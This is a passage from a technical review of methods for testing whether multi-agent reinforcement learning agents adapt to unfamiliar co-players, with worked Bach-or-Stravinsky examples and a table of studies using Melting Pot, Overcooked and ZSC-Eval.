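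The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their stronger persuasion. A persuasive newcomer can do well by getting the group to change its plans, without recognising the group's norms. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which groups need to do to maintain a norm.

Several teams reported much higher scores during practice than in the final test, and some agents lost track of their task or did something other than what their code intended. These failures could be due as much to the small model as to a lack of social skill. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, for which *NormGym*'s tests of unfamiliar norms are more relevant.

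### Telling adaptation from competence

An agent can score well with unfamiliar co-players because it adapts to them or because it is good at the game. Four kinds of test help distinguish these explanations.

Swapping the co-player during an episode tests whether an agent adapts. If it does, its return should fall after the swap and then recover. For example, player 1 could play ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky with a B-player and then, without a break, ten more with an S-player.

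| Swap | Always plays B: before, after | Opens with B, then copies: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| From B-player to S-player | 40, 0 | 40, 18 |
| From S-player to B-player | 0, 40 | 18, 36 |

If researchers only swapped an S-player for a B-player, an agent that always played B would appear to adapt well. The test is reliable only if they swap co-players in both directions or record what the agent does as well as what it earns. Mon-Williams and colleagues kept such a record in the Overcooked test described earlier, in which the agent gave its partner the other job after the swap. The agent's memory state also came to resemble its state in episodes where it had worked with the second type of partner from the start. Tang and colleagues swapped co-players in both directions in their version of Agar.io, where players' interests partly conflict.

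Removing an agent's memory stops it from using earlier moves to recognise its co-player. Mon-Williams and colleagues included an agent without memory in their comparison, but its low scores are hard to interpret because memory also helps an agent keep track of the kitchen. A cleaner test would pair a trained agent with a new co-player but give it the memory it had formed with a previous one. If that memory contains a model of the previous co-player, the agent should at first behave as though it were still playing with them. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose transferring memories between episodes, but they did not try it.

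An agent may not need memory to pass a test that seems to require it. Knott and colleagues designed situations in which a cook has to notice that its partner is standing still or moving at random, and then take over the partner's work. A planning program that didn't track its partner's past behaviour still passed 75% of these tests, more than any of the trained agents, all of which had memory. This was probably because taking over the work made sense whatever the partner was like. Pairs of tests could avoid this problem by presenting the same situation after two different histories, each calling for a different response. An agent that ignored the history could then pass only one test in each pair.

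One test is to plot the agent's behaviour against its co-player's. Madhushani and colleagues did this with rates of cooperation in their social dilemmas, as described earlier. Mon-Williams and colleagues similarly compared a partner's relative speed at two jobs with the time it spent on each. The test works best with co-players that don't react to the agent, such as constant cooperators and defectors. The two berry scenarios in Melting Pot would suit it well if researchers compared the colours that visitors planted in each group.

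**Comparing returns with the best response to each co-player.** Dividing an agent's return by the best possible return with the same co-player gives the fraction of the achievable return that it earned. Suppose agent C always plays B. Agent D opens with B and then copies its co-player, but clumsiness keeps it from reaching any concert in a quarter of the rounds. The table shows their expected returns over ten rounds as player 1.

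| | With a B-player | With an S-player | Average if 90% are B-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| C | 40 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 36 |
| D | 30 (75%) | 13.5 (67.5%) | 28.4 |

C does best on average when most co-players are B-players, but the percentages show that only D adapts. An agent that ignores its co-player and plays B in a share *p* of rounds gets a fraction *p* of the best return with a B-player and at most 1 − *p* with an S-player, so its two percentages can't add up to more than 100%. D's add up to 142.5%, so it must be responding to its co-player.

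The best response is hard to find. Melting Pot's exploiters are meant to approximate it, but in 16 scenarios of the 2022 version the standard exploiter did no better than a random agent. Some exploiters had to learn against opponents that were too strong from the start, and others failed because they were too selfish in games that required cooperation. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by using scripted partners in a game simple enough that the best response could be calculated exactly. For games with shared rewards, *ZSC-Eval* (2023) trains a best response to each test partner and measures how close an agent comes to it. It also chooses test partners whose best responses differ, so that no single way of playing suits them all.

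The following table shows which studies used each test.

| Test | Games with shared rewards | Games with partly conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the co-player | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
| Removing memory | Mon-Williams and colleagues | – |
| Plotting behaviour against the co-player's | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Madhushani and colleagues |
| Comparing returns with best responses | *ZSC-Eval*; Sriraman and colleagues | Leibo and colleagues; Madhushani and colleagues; Huynh and colleagues |

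In mixed-motive games, Wang, Jin and colleagues came closest to removing memory by taking out the part of their agent that used predictions about co-players. None of these studies ran all four tests, and none changed the norm of a whole group partway through an episode. Researchers could make such a change with Melting Pot's existing components by replacing the twelve green-planting players with twelve red-planting ones halfway through. They could then repeat the episode in the opposite order and record what the four visitors plant each time.
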